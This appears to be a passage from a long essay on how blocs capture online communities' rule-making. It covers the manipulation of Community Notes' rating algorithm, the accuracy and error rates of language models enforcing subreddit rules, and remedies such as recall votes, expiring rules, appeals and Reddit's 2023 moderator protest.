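The best evidence on how blocs attack a system that requires agreement across groups comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has adopted the same basic algorithm. The algorithm selects notes, but a forum could easily use it to choose rules.

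The algorithm has no fixed groups. It models the rating that user u gives note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the user is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single scale of opinion, which usually corresponds to left and right in politics. If only people at one end like a note, the last term accounts for their enthusiasm and i_n stays low. If people at both ends like it, the last term can't explain that, so i_n rises. X generally publishes a note when i_n exceeds 0.40.

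A thousand like-minded supporters therefore achieve little by praising the same note. However, the algorithm learns a user's position only from past ratings, and people can choose how to rate. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used real ratings up to January 2025 to simulate an attack in which one group ran several accounts that had built up different political histories and then agreed about a single note. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median, fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% over the threshold, or 7.0% when the fake accounts kept to the range of positions they had reached in the simulation. No note that raters had clearly judged unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings.

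The researchers estimate that the attack would cost about $30 a note, nearly all of it for the phone numbers that X requires. A long campaign would probably cost more, because their analysis covers only the core of the algorithm. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, and recalculates scores without its most active raters. Five of the seven researchers work or have worked for X's parent company, which gives them unusually good access and an interest in showing that the system can be defended.

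Blocking a note takes less deception. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated raters and notes. Some of the raters marked down every helpful note that leaned a particular way and otherwise behaved normally. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, almost none of the helpful notes they targeted appeared, and notes leaning the other way were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political side, as few as 5% could be enough.

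A group that makes up 5% of raters can be a tiny part of the community. At the turnout rates in the gardeners' open vote, a bloc with 0.2% of the members would cast 9% of the votes.

Community Notes has a filter that ignores people whose ratings often differ from the final verdict. In the simulations, it caught most bad raters while they were rare. In a test where bad raters marked down helpful notes of every kind, the filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of raters, because by then they were influencing the verdicts their ratings were compared with. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes that lean one way. In their simulations, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%. A forum could likewise watch for a kind of proposal that suddenly stops passing.

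Requiring broad agreement can block good proposals as well as bad ones. Only 7.9% of the notes in X's January 2025 data had reached "helpful" status, and Truong and colleagues found that the algorithm held back a large share of good notes even when all the raters were honest. A forum that chose its rules this way would pass few bad ones but might take a long time to pass some it needed.

X's newest defence brings back random invitation. As well as accepting volunteered ratings, X asks some contributors to rate particular notes. It now recalculates each note's score from the requested ratings alone, and doesn't show the note if the result differs too much from the overall score. An attacker can therefore no longer choose which accounts count. Using a cost model rather than observations of real attackers, Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an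 attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000.

The gardening forum could do something similar with very little software by holding its open vote and also putting the question to 400 members drawn at random. About eight of the 400 would belong to the bloc. If all eight replied and half of the others did, the bloc would make up 4% of the answers, compared with 50.5% of the open vote. A large gap between the two results would be a reason to delay the ban and find out who had been voting. The moderators shouldn't draw the sample themselves, in case some of them work for the seed company. On a Reddit forum, Reddit would have to draw it, since it holds the list of accounts.

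## What changes when a model does the enforcing

Nearly all the evidence on capture comes from communities where people did most of the enforcing. Much of it still applies when a model takes over, because people still write the rules and decide who else may change them. But a volunteer can run out of time, read a rule differently from the person who wrote it, or refuse to apply it. These limits have restricted what a bloc could do with a rule. A model removes some of them and makes mistakes of its own.

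### When volunteers' time stops being the limit

Suppose a large gardening forum narrowly votes to ban posts about lawns because many members think lawns waste water. The rule applies to 800 posts a day, but the volunteers can review only 200, so at least 600 stay up. Lawn owners complain but keep posting. Then the moderators have a model enforce the rule, and it can act on all 800. The rule now removes four times as many posts, though its wording hasn't changed.

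Members who voted for a ban may have wanted looser enforcement than a model would provide. Members of r/ChangeMyView greatly underestimated how often even human moderators removed comments. A vote for a rule is therefore weak evidence that members want a model to enforce it every time.

Volunteers also choose how to use their 200 reviews. If half the team thinks the lawn rule is silly, they can deal with spam instead, and the rule's supporters have to persuade them or do the work themselves. When a model does the enforcing, the supporters only need to control the rule's wording and the model's settings. This helps a bloc that can win one vote but can't supply volunteers every evening.

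Automated enforcement began before language models were good enough to help. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial, all before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bots took 44% of these actions. On forums like these, volunteers' time no longer limited the enforcement of any rule that a moderator could reduce to a list of words. Language models extend this to rules about tone, relevance and good faith, which previously required a person to read the post.

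Strict enforcement can also turn people against a bad rule. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. If a community bans posts about lawns, lawn owners who lose every post have more reason to organise than those who lose one in four. But they need somewhere to organise, and the model may remove their complaints because they mention lawns.

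Enforcement by a model could also make capture harder, by freeing ordinary moderators from depending on a few tireless colleagues. Suppose one of the forum's six moderators does 150 of the 200 daily reviews. The other five may dislike how this person treats newcomers, but if they object and their colleague quits, they have to do another 150 reviews a day. Robert Michels thought that officials gained power partly by becoming hard to replace in this way. If a model does the routine work, the five can manage without their colleague, and people with only twenty minutes a day can become moderators.

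This argument is good when the whole team controls the model's settings. If the tireless moderator is the only one who understands the settings, the others depend on that person as much as before. Some of the work will stay with people in any case. An interviewee told the Columbia Journalism Review that AI can help overburdened moderators but can't replace them, because most people won't accept being calmed down by a chatbot.

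### The model as part-author

Bishop Benjamin Hoadly argued in a 1717 sermon that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the true lawgiver. A model's authority on a forum is less than absolute because moderators can reverse its decisions, but its interpretation of the rule is final for every post that nobody reviews.

A rule against "low-effort posts" leaves most of the decision to whoever interprets it. A photograph of a wilting fern captioned "help" could be seen as low effort or as the way beginners ask for advice. Human moderators, who usually belonged to the community, used to decide. Now a model decides by judging the rule's intent, and on Reddit the company chooses the model. If Reddit replaces it, the meaning of "low effort" could change overnight on every forum that uses the rule, even though no moderator has edited anything. OpenAI gave a similar warning about the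 model that ranked answers under its Model Spec.

Written rules contain little of what moderators do. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ChatGPT could predict which comments moderators had removed from 97 subreddits in 2016 and 2017. It scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of removals a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. A much smaller model trained on each subreddit's past removals scored 0.81.

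The rules did help on some forums. On r/fantasyfootball they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the small trained model reached 0.82. It had learned moderators' habits that the rules didn't mention or only hinted at. On r/politics, for example, users were accusing each other of being Russian spies, so the word "Russian" was a strong sign that moderators would remove a comment, which an outsider could hardly have learned from a rule about civility.

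### Tests on real subreddit rules

Early language models were mediocre at applying community rules. In *Watch Your Language* (2024), Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits and found a median accuracy of 64%. *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need* (2023) reported that for half of AskHistorians' rules, GPT-4 and Llama-2 either missed many violations or flagged many innocent comments.

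The largest recent test is *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026). It collected 13,371 comments that moderators of 1,989 subreddits had publicly said broke a rule, and paired each with a comment from the same discussion that had drawn no such response. A model was given one comment at a time, along with the subreddit's rules, and had to pick the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken. Always answering that no rule was broken would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 58% on the test data, and including the rest of the discussion improved its score by less than three percentage points.

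| Type of rule | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civility | 69% |
| Language | 66% |
| Self-promotion | 63% |
| Giving evidence | 47% |
| Relevance | 44% |
| Low effort | 43% |

The model did best on rules that many forums share and worst on several that depend on what a particular forum is for. Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models learn universal standards in training and struggle with local ones. The pattern is weaker than it looks in the table, because across all types of rule, accuracy was only loosely related to how common the type was. If their explanation is right, though, models are least reliable on the rules that give communities the best reason to write their own. A history forum and a joke forum that used the same model might gradually come to enforce the same idea of a good comment.

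These scores probably understate how well the model would do in use. On r/santamonica, somebody wrote "You must work for Dell" and then insulted Dell, a businessman. The moderators had cited a rule against calling people paid shills, while GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others. That counted as an error, although either rule would have justified removing the comment. Some of the comments counted as innocent may also have broken a rule without any moderator noticing. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which probably do better.

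A platform that switches models can change what its communities forbid without meaning to. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) compared Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice and a probability instead of written text. On comments from six large subreddits in the same collection, both models received the same rules and the same five similar past decisions. Jev gave the right answer 65% of the time and Laya 37%, so the two must have given different answers for at least 28% of the comments.

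Models also do worse where human moderators disagree. Alipour and colleagues tested six models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputes in which one moderator had reversed another. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed decisions and about 0.51 on disputed ones, where random guessing would score roughly 0.5. Alipour and colleagues treated the last moderator's decision as correct, so part of the low score may reflect cases with no agreed answer. But a model that removes posts automatically still has to decide these cases, and it then applies its guess to every similar post.

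### Learning from what moderators did

Showing a model past decisions sometimes teaches it local customs. On comments from the six subreddits, Jev was right 53% of the time with the rules alone, and adding past decisions raised that by about 12 percentage points. Laya did slightly worse with them than without. When the method works, it shifts some influence over how the rules are interpreted from the platform back to the community.

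But past decisions include habits as well as rules, and a model may not be able to tell them apart. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an artificial community of language-model agents debating exam questions. The established agents enforced a silly hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If a newcomer agent broke the norm, they withheld their reasoning and answered "No response." They shared their reasoning once it complied, which helped it answer correctly.

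Newcomers that could only look back over the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm. Wynn and colleagues then added a component, often running on a stronger model, to infer the norm and edit the newcomer's messages to fit it. The component helped considerably, though results varied with the type of norm and the model.

In the next experiment, agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component's description of it also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only other agents' habits.

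Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other agents time-wasting habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children in similar experiments imitate pointless actions less when those actions put them at a disadvantage. The newcomers were told about the limit but kept copying, and most of them got worse at both the exam questions and the norm.

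Rules Hub works from a written rule, which is much easier than guessing a hidden one, so the study provides little evidence of how well Rules Hub follows its instructions. The study is more relevant to tools that learn from moderators' past decisions. Suppose the gardening forum's moderators remove insults, and one of them, out of irritation, also deletes posts written in capitals. A model that learned from their removals might treat capitals as a violation.

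Capture is more dangerous when a model learns from past moderation decisions than when it reads written rules. A group that relies on written rules has to put its aims into the text, where critics can quote them. If the model learns from past decisions, the group only has to delete its critics' posts by hand for a few months. The model can then learn to remove similar posts, even though the published rules still only require civility.

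### How a 95% accurate model can be mostly wrong

Suppose 10,000 posts arrive on a forum and 2% of them, or 200, break a rule. A model that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post removes 190 of the violations. It also removes 5% of the 9,800 harmless posts, or 490, so 72% of its 680 removals are mistakes.

More generally, if a share p of posts break the rules, and the model removes a share r of those and a share f of the harmless ones, the proportion of its removals that are mistaken is

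f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + rp).

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Assumption changed | Correct removals | Mistaken removals | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 490 | 72% |
| The model catches 99% of violations | 198 | 490 | 71% |
| It removes only 1% of harmless posts | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| It removes only 0.1% of harmless posts | 190 | about 10 | 5% |
| 10% of posts break a rule | 950 | 450 | 32% |
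| It sees only 400 reported posts, including all 200 violations | 190 | 10 | 5% |

Catching more violations barely helps, because there are so few of them. Removing fewer harmless posts helps much more, as does showing the model only posts that members have reported. Human moderators mostly work from reports, so a person who is also right 95% of the time makes far fewer mistaken removals. Relying on reports does give some power to whoever reports most, and the seed company's 2,000 supporters could fill the model's queue with posts by customers of rival companies.

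A model may clear well under 95% of harmless posts when the material is difficult. In the PluRule test results that Mazzoni and Failla list, GPT-5.2 cleared only 69% of the innocent comments when it saw them without the surrounding discussion. At that rate it would remove about 3,000 of the forum's 9,800 harmless posts. But the test comments came from discussions in which somebody had broken a rule, and most posts on an ordinary forum are easier to judge.

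If the gardeners previewed the rule on 1,000 old posts, an error rate of 5% would be obvious. They would see about 68 removals, 49 of them wrong, and would presumably not switch the rule on. Rarer mistakes are harder to find. An error that affects one post in 5,000 has only about an 18% chance of appearing in that preview, yet at 10,000 posts a day it would remove some 700 posts a year. The same few people might write most of those posts, perhaps because they share a dialect or a hobby that the model misreads. Human moderators make mistakes too, but one may leave up a post that another would wrongly remove.

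People can correct a model's mistakes if they have time to look. Automated moderation on Reddit has long depended on such corrections. One keyword filter, meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains the keyword "tren". Bots took part in nearly half the disputed actions that Alipour and colleagues studied. When a bot acted first and a person last, the person had usually approved something the bot had just removed. But the gardeners' volunteers can manage 200 reviews, which would cover less than a third of the model's 680 removals.

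Moderators could check only the decisions the model is unsure about. On the six large subreddits, Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.8 in 45% of its decisions and was right in about 80% of those, compared with 65% overall. Moderators would still have to check the other 55%, and about one in five of the decisions they skipped would be wrong. Laya was that confident in only 2% of its decisions, and about half of those were right.

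### Two rules out of eight

Some moderators were unimpressed with Rules Hub from the start. In *Reddit mods*, a news brief on a design firm's website, Scott quotes a moderator's comment from r/modnews, where Reddit tells moderators about changes: "Automod is load bearing". The moderator said Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing Automod but said that moving communities to it was still the goal.

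Scott's brief is a second-hand account, and its byline, "By Ray with my favorite human, Benjamin Scott", suggests that software wrote some of it. Its exact wording may therefore be unreliable. The substance is believable because Horne also reported that Reddit considered the tool unready for larger or more complicated communities. One moderator's count can't show how well Rules Hub works in other communities, and Reddit said in September that it was extending the tool to more kinds of rules.

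If a model can enforce only some of a forum's rules, members will mostly experience those rules. The rest still depend on volunteers with limited time, so the model's abilities affect the forum's priorities as much as the moderators' wishes do. They can also favour one side of a dispute. The seed company's ban on recommending rivals is easy for a model to enforce, because the rivals' names appear in the posts. Its opponents want a rule that members must disclose who employs them, which is much harder to enforce because a post doesn't show who its writer works for.

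### An unfair rule, accurately applied

Suppose the seed company gets its ban on recommending rival companies, and the model enforces it without mistakes. The preview lists the posts that recommend rivals, the log records the correct rule for each removal, and a human reviewer who checks whether each post broke the rule always agrees with the model. These checks can establish that decisions match the text of the rule, but the problem with a captured rule is the text itself, and an accurate model makes that rule more effective.

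Someone who studies the totals in the moderation logs can still find clues to capture. Three hundred posts removed in a month might all mention the same three companies and come mostly from long-standing members who have broken no other rule. Removals might jump on the day somebody changed the rule's wording. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models to identify which rule a comment had broken, and they suggest using these models to simulate rule changes and to compare a community's stated rules with those it enforces. A suspicious member could run last month's posts through a model twice, once with the old wording and once with the new, and list the posts for which the decision changed.

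A log of removals would show who lost from the change, and perhaps who gained. That wouldn't be enough to show capture, because a ban on spam also falls heavily on a few sellers and most members are glad of it. The gardener would also need to know what other members want and whether they have a workable way to reverse the rule, which the log doesn't record.

The gardener would first have to get the log. Moderators review the logs in Rules Hub, so if the seed company controls the moderators, it also controls the evidence. Subreddits can publish their moderation records by inviting an account called publicmodlogs, but a captured subreddit has little reason to. Even on the 24 subreddits that had invited it, moderators and bots had left an interpretable reason for only about 16% of the comments they acted on. Rules Hub could improve on that by recording why each rule triggered. Lemmy, an open-source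 alternative to Reddit, makes its moderation records public through a free interface, so critics there don't need a moderator's permission to see them.

Human review also brings out disagreements between moderators, which can be an early sign that part of the team thinks a rule has gone wrong. About one in seven of the actions that Alipour and colleagues studied belonged to a disputed case, and the moderator who reversed a colleague was usually the more experienced of the two. These disputes often concerned members' complaints about the moderators and their policies. If the model removes posts automatically, moderators may never see the ones they would have argued about. The gardeners could have it send posts to the queue instead. That would preserve the arguments but lose much of the time the model had saved them. If the seed company's employees hold every moderator's seat, though, the team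 will have no one from outside the company to disagree with them.

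## How rule-writers can be challenged and replaced

In *Governable Spaces* (2024), Nathan Schneider compares online groups with a garden club that elected Schneider's mother president. The club's bylaws fill eight pages of its handbook, and members have used rules like these since the 1960s to make decisions and settle disputes. When Schneider ran an email list for 500 people, the software offered no way to hold an election, resolve a dispute or adopt bylaws. Schneider could have organised a vote, but nothing would have obliged the list's administrators to act on the result.

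Schneider calls this implicit feudalism, a bias in software and custom towards communities that administrators rule like fiefs. On Reddit, for example, the software puts a subreddit's founder in charge, lets moderators remove only colleagues who joined the team after them, and gives members no way to take these powers back. In an earlier essay, *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life*, Schneider also writes that platform companies hold the same absolute power over administrators, and suggests that people who know only such communities may come to doubt that they could govern themselves.

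It would matter less that an unrepresentative group wrote the rules if members could overturn them. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that power stops being arbitrary when people can effectively contest its decisions, whether or not they ever consented to them. On this view, a civility rule that three gardeners wrote in a private chat gains some legitimacy each year that members could overturn it but don't. But their silence means little if challenging the rule would have taken months of work or led moderators to ban them.

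| Remedy | Who can start it | Main cost | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A set number of members | Signatures and a fresh vote | A bloc hounds moderators who oppose it |
| Fixed terms | Nobody, since the date is set | Lost experience | Allies take turns in office |
| Limit on forums per moderator | Usually the platform | Lost experience | A moderator leaves a friend in charge |
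| Expiry dates for rules | Nobody, since the date is set | Regular renewal votes | Opponents of a good rule let it lapse |
| Appeal | Someone whose post a moderator or model removed | Reviewers' time | Moderators judge their own rule |
| Outside review | Anyone who complains, or the reviewer | Time to understand the dispute | The reviewer pursues its own interests |
| Leaving | Any member | Lost archive and readers | Moderators drive their critics out |

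### Recall and re-election

For years, recall was voluntary for English Wikipedia's administrators. Those who volunteered set their own terms and could back out. Wikipedia's list of past recall requests includes one administrator who hadn't yet set any terms when an editor asked for them, and who refused to bend to the editor's "sudden whims". Another withdrew from the scheme when a request arrived in December 2007, then reconsidered and went through with it.

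In 2024 Wikipedia's editors agreed on a recall procedure that binds every administrator, though the Signpost's *News and notes* (2024) reported that their discussion had waited several months for somebody to close it. In Wikipedia's 2024 requests for adminship review, editors considered petition thresholds ranging from 25 signatures in a month to 75 in six months. In August 2025, Wikipedia's administrator recall page required 25 signatures within 30 days. Any editor with 500 edits and an account at least 30 days old could start or sign a petition.

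If a petition succeeds, the administrator has 30 days to seek re-election. Support of 60% is enough to stay in office, and between 50% and 60% the bureaucrats judge whether the community wants the administrator to stay. An administrator can instead run in one of the site's regular elections, where 55% is enough. Nobody can petition against an administrator who won a vote in the past 12 months, or start a new petition within six months of a failed one. These waiting periods prevent harassment, but they also protect an administrator who won dishonestly from petitions for a year.

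Editors do use the procedure. Wikipedia's administrator recall page lists a petition from June 2025 that succeeded on the day it opened, either because 25 people signed within hours or because the administrator agreed to stand again. Another, that July, took 20 days. In a discussion in the Signpost (2024), one reader could hardly imagine an administrator surviving the vote after a successful petition. An administrator who had faced a petition thought the chance of surviving would have been much better if it had reached 25 signatures only on the last day. If the first reader is right, the petition largely decides the outcome, which gives 25 people out of many thousands of editors a great deal of power.

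The procedure would have had a serious gap on Croatian Wikipedia because it doesn't remove checkusers or bureaucrats from those roles, and friendly checkusers protected the Croatian group. Critics the group had blocked also couldn't have signed a petition.

Recall can also help a bloc. Suppose the gardening forum copies Wikipedia's pass mark, and all 980 voters outside the seed company's bloc support a moderator who opposes the company. The company would need 981 votes to pass its ban on recommending rivals, but only 654 to bring the moderator's support below 60%, where staying in office is no longer certain. So a pass mark above half, meant to make moderators accountable, makes it easier for the company to remove its opponent than to pass its ban.

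When moderators serve fixed terms and must stand for re-election, members can vote them out without first collecting signatures against someone who can ban them. According to Wikipedia's administrator election page, English Wikipedia's editors tried elections in October 2024 and then approved them permanently, with one every five months. But these elections choose new administrators, and existing ones need not stand again unless a petition succeeds.

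A strict term limit also forces out experienced people. The 110 Reddit moderators surveyed for *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) had an average of 5.1 years of experience. Determined allies can get around the limit by swapping places. When Russia's constitution barred Vladimir Putin from a third consecutive presidential term in 2008, Dmitry Medvedev became president, made Putin prime minister, and stepped aside for Putin to return as president four years later.

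### Rules that expire

New moderators inherit their predecessors' rules, and a model will keep enforcing a rule long after its author has gone. Communities therefore need a way to replace rules as well as the people who write them. If a rule has an expiry date, it lapses unless the community renews it.

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation can't bind the next. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of all living adults would be dead in a little under 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after 19. A forum's members come and go much faster. If half of a gardening forum's active members leave every two years, the same reasoning implies that its rules should expire after two years.

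Madison replied that expiring laws would create uncertainty and encourage factions to fight over every renewal. The burden looks manageable on a forum. Fiesler and colleagues found an average of about seven rules per subreddit among those in their sample that had rules, so if each rule expired after two years, a typical subreddit would hold one renewal vote every three or four months. Much of that effort would go into rules that few people dispute. Van Koevering and colleagues found that, relative to how many rules there were of each type, rules about staying on topic and being civil changed least and rules about enforcement changed most. But their archive held only four or five snapshots of a typical subreddit, so it could miss changes between them.

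Low turnout is the larger problem. If renewal needs a quorum of 5,000 gardeners and only 1,980 vote, the civility rule lapses along with the seed company's ban. A bloc could also end a rule by abstaining. The forum could avoid both problems by asking a random sample of members whether to renew each rule. It could also limit expiry to rules that came from a small vote or a private chat, since those have the weakest claim to last.

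Expiry dates need enforcing, because moderators who control the model's settings could ignore them or renew every rule in one click. If Reddit built expiry dates into Rules Hub, the model could stop applying a rule on the day it lapsed, whatever the moderators thought of it. Reddit would have to help only once, when it wrote the software.

### Appeals and outside review

An appeal is the easiest remedy for one wrongly removed post, but it usually leaves the rule unchanged. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a subreddit about open-source software, restricted posts involving AI. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* that the new rules also covered a project's age, its number of contributors, its existing audience and its creator's English. After a backlash, the moderators promised to revisit the rules and spoke of making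 exceptions. Three days after the announcement, they hadn't reconciled those exceptions with the written rules. An exception lets one developer post but doesn't help others who read the rule and give up.

An appeal against a captured rule can work only if the reviewer can examine how the community adopted the rule and can suspend it. The moderators who wrote the rule are badly placed to review it. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take many of a platform's moderation decisions to an independent dispute body, but that body's decisions don't bind the platform, and it is unclear how far the right extends to removals by volunteer moderators.

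English Wikipedia has several layers of outside review. According to Wikipedia's administrators page, bureaucrats and an elected Arbitration Committee sit above administrators, with stewards and Wikimedia Foundation staff beyond them. The main advantage of outsiders is that they don't depend on the local group for a job or for information about suspicious accounts. The main drawback is delay, and on Croatian Wikipedia outsiders took years to remove the administrators. Reddit's outside reviewer is the company, which can act much faster but has its own commercial interests.

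### The Reddit protest of 2023

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge outside developers for access to its data, saying that AI developers had been training language models on Reddit comments for free. The price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests also made popular phone apps such as Apollo, which had about 900,000 daily users, too expensive to run (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025, *Reddit Rehab*). Many moderators relied on these apps for tools that Reddit's own app lacked.

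Moderators protested by making their subreddits private, which shut out nearly everyone. *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* (Morris, 2023) reported that about 7,200 had closed by mid-morning on June 12. Nearly 9,000 closed that week, and Fortune (2023) reported that more than 4,000 were still closed that Friday, including r/music and r/videos, which have tens of millions of subscribers. Platformer's *What we're learning from the Reddit blackout* cites an estimate that Reddit's traffic fell by 6.6%.

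Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, first said that he respected communities' decisions to go private. Within days he compared moderators to a "landed gentry" and was considering letting users vote them out. The company then gave moderators deadlines to reopen. Peters, in *Reddit is telling protesting mods their communities 'will not' stay private*, reports that Reddit cited a rule requiring moderators to be active and engaged. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) records that Reddit replaced moderators of large subreddits who refused to reopen.

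On one reading, Reddit was correcting a small group of unaccountable moderators. Eleven people ran r/Philadelphia, and one told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that the decision to join the protest had been easy. That decision cut off everyone else, including people who had never heard of the app Apollo. Moderators also had their own stake in the apps. Some then used their control of the rules to continue the protest. One team reopened under pressure but stopped requiring members to do basic research before posting and loosened its definition of spam.

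Waltenberger and colleagues go further, saying that moderators' agitation probably caused more discontent than the charges did. They measured people's comments and departures but didn't ask why people were angry, so this is more a guess than a finding.

On the other reading, the company was overriding communities that had already decided. Slashdot's *Is Reddit Dying?* recounts that when moderators of two forums asked members to vote on ending the protest, the members overwhelmingly backed a joke alternative, allowing only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Techdirt's *Reddit Ramps Up Its Threats To Protesting Mods, As Ad Buyers Leave* dismisses Huffman's talk of democracy as a pretence.

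Neither side had good evidence of what members wanted. People who cared about the protest were the most likely to vote, and some of the support for John Oliver was surely just for fun. But Reddit could have polled a random sample of each large forum's users, as Facebook could have done in 2012.

The removals fit the second reading better. According to The Verge, one Reddit employee removed the whole moderator team of r/MildlyInteresting and another reinstated it. The company wouldn't explain either decision. Techdirt's *Reddit Kicks Out Protesting Mods* reported that Reddit also removed the moderators of r/malefashionadvice, leaving a staff account as the only moderator. The Verge's *Reddit's replacement mods may be putting its communities at risk* later described fears that the replacements Reddit chose lacked expertise. Most readers may well have been glad to get their forums back. Still,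 Reddit made moderators answer to the company, and it would have given members a vote if it had wanted moderators to answer to them.

In 2024 Reddit made the change lasting by requiring moderators to get its approval before they take a public community private. Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy* reports that approval is automatic if the community has fewer than 5,000 members or is less than 30 days old, and that the company promises to answer other requests within 24 hours. Reddit argued, correctly, that going private takes a community away from its own members. The policy protects members from a few moderators who want to close their forum, but members who vote to close it also need the company's permission.

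### At most five large communities each

Reddit's next restriction, announced in September 2025, would stop anyone from moderating more than five communities with over 100,000 weekly visitors each. Accounts of the threshold differ, but Reddit's own notice, which a user called Otter quoted on the rival site Lemmy, puts it at "100k weekly visitors", and Dexerto's *Reddit removes subscriber counts to better show subreddit activity* gives the same figure. The confusion may come from the way Reddit calculates it. Creator Handbook explains that Reddit counts the different people who visit in seven days and averages that number over 28 days.

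Reddit let affected moderators prepare from January 2026, for example by moving into advisory roles. According to *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama*, those still over the limit would start to lose powers in March. Reddit's notice scheduled the changes over six months, from late March to around the end of September.

Reddit says the limit affects less than 0.1% of active moderators, but each moderator affected helped to run at least six very large communities. In the 2025 survey, the typical moderator looked after two subreddits of any size, and one looked after 64. In Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, Huffman said the company made the change because "distinct communities require distinct leaders".

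Moderators found a way around an older version of this rule. Reddit once limited how many default communities, those shown to every new user, a person could moderate. The Daily Dot reported that r/WTF then left the default list, so its moderators who were over the limit no longer had to step down, and that one moderator received an exception. A limit based on weekly visitors is harder to avoid because a community can't opt out of its visitor count, but a departing moderator can still recommend a friend as a replacement.

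Nobody appears to have published evidence of the new limit's effects. Shared moderators seem to carry some rules from one forum to another, so if the limit is working, large forums should copy each other's wording less after March 2026. Even then, the limit would not stop a group from taking over a single forum. Ten seed company employees could hold every moderator seat on the gardening forum without any of them moderating another.

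### Leaving, and what members can do without permission

In his post, Huffman tells people whose views aren't represented to create the community they want. Schneider's essay likewise describes competition between administrators as the main check on their quality under implicit feudalism. The 2023 protest provides a rare measurement of how many people leave.

Waltenberger and colleagues followed 9,125 people who had posted in forums about six of the apps that closed. The average number active each day was 22% lower that autumn than in the spring, and their comments fell by 16%. On June 30, the day before the apps closed, 331 of them made their last comment. About six a day had done so over the previous six months, so some of the decline was ordinary turnover. About 45% of those who had publicly threatened to leave did so. The researchers found no discernible effect on overall activity in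 ten of the large subreddits these people used most.

These were among the people with the most reason to leave, and most of them stayed. They could also switch apps and keep the same forums, an option that a gardener in a captured forum doesn't have. Departures can even help the bloc. If 500 of the 980 gardeners who voted against the seed company leave, the company's share of the next vote rises from 50.5% to about 68%.

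A rival forum on the same platform also exists only as long as the platform allows it. After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate for harassment in 2015, its users set up replacements, and Reddit quickly banned those too, according to *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021). That was a good use of the power, but the company could use it against any successor. Moving to another site has drawbacks too. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) cites research in which alternative sites struggled to offer the same variety of communities.

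Language models make it easier for a community to take its rules along when it leaves a site. An Automod configuration works only on Reddit, but gardeners could copy a rule written in plain English to another site and have a downloadable model apply it.

Most of the other remedies need someone in power to cooperate. Recall needs an honest count and someone willing to remove the loser, and an appeal needs a reviewer who didn't write the rule. Fixed terms and expiry dates need cooperation mainly when they are set up, if software then carries them out. These remedies can make up for an unrepresentative start if a community adopts them before a bloc arrives and members have a real chance of winning. On Reddit today, a founder who wrote the rules alone can usually refuse all of these remedies.

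Besides leaving, members and moderators can stop working. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had forbidden its volunteer moderators to remove AI-generated posts. The moderators went on strike in 2023, and *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* reports that the company agreed after negotiations to let them remove such posts. The company probably gave up much less by agreeing than Reddit would have by meeting its protesters' demands. A moderators' strike will be weaker on a forum where a model removes most of the unwanted posts, because the owner can run the forum for longer without them. The members who answer questions on a gardening forum, for example, would be harder to replace than its moderators.
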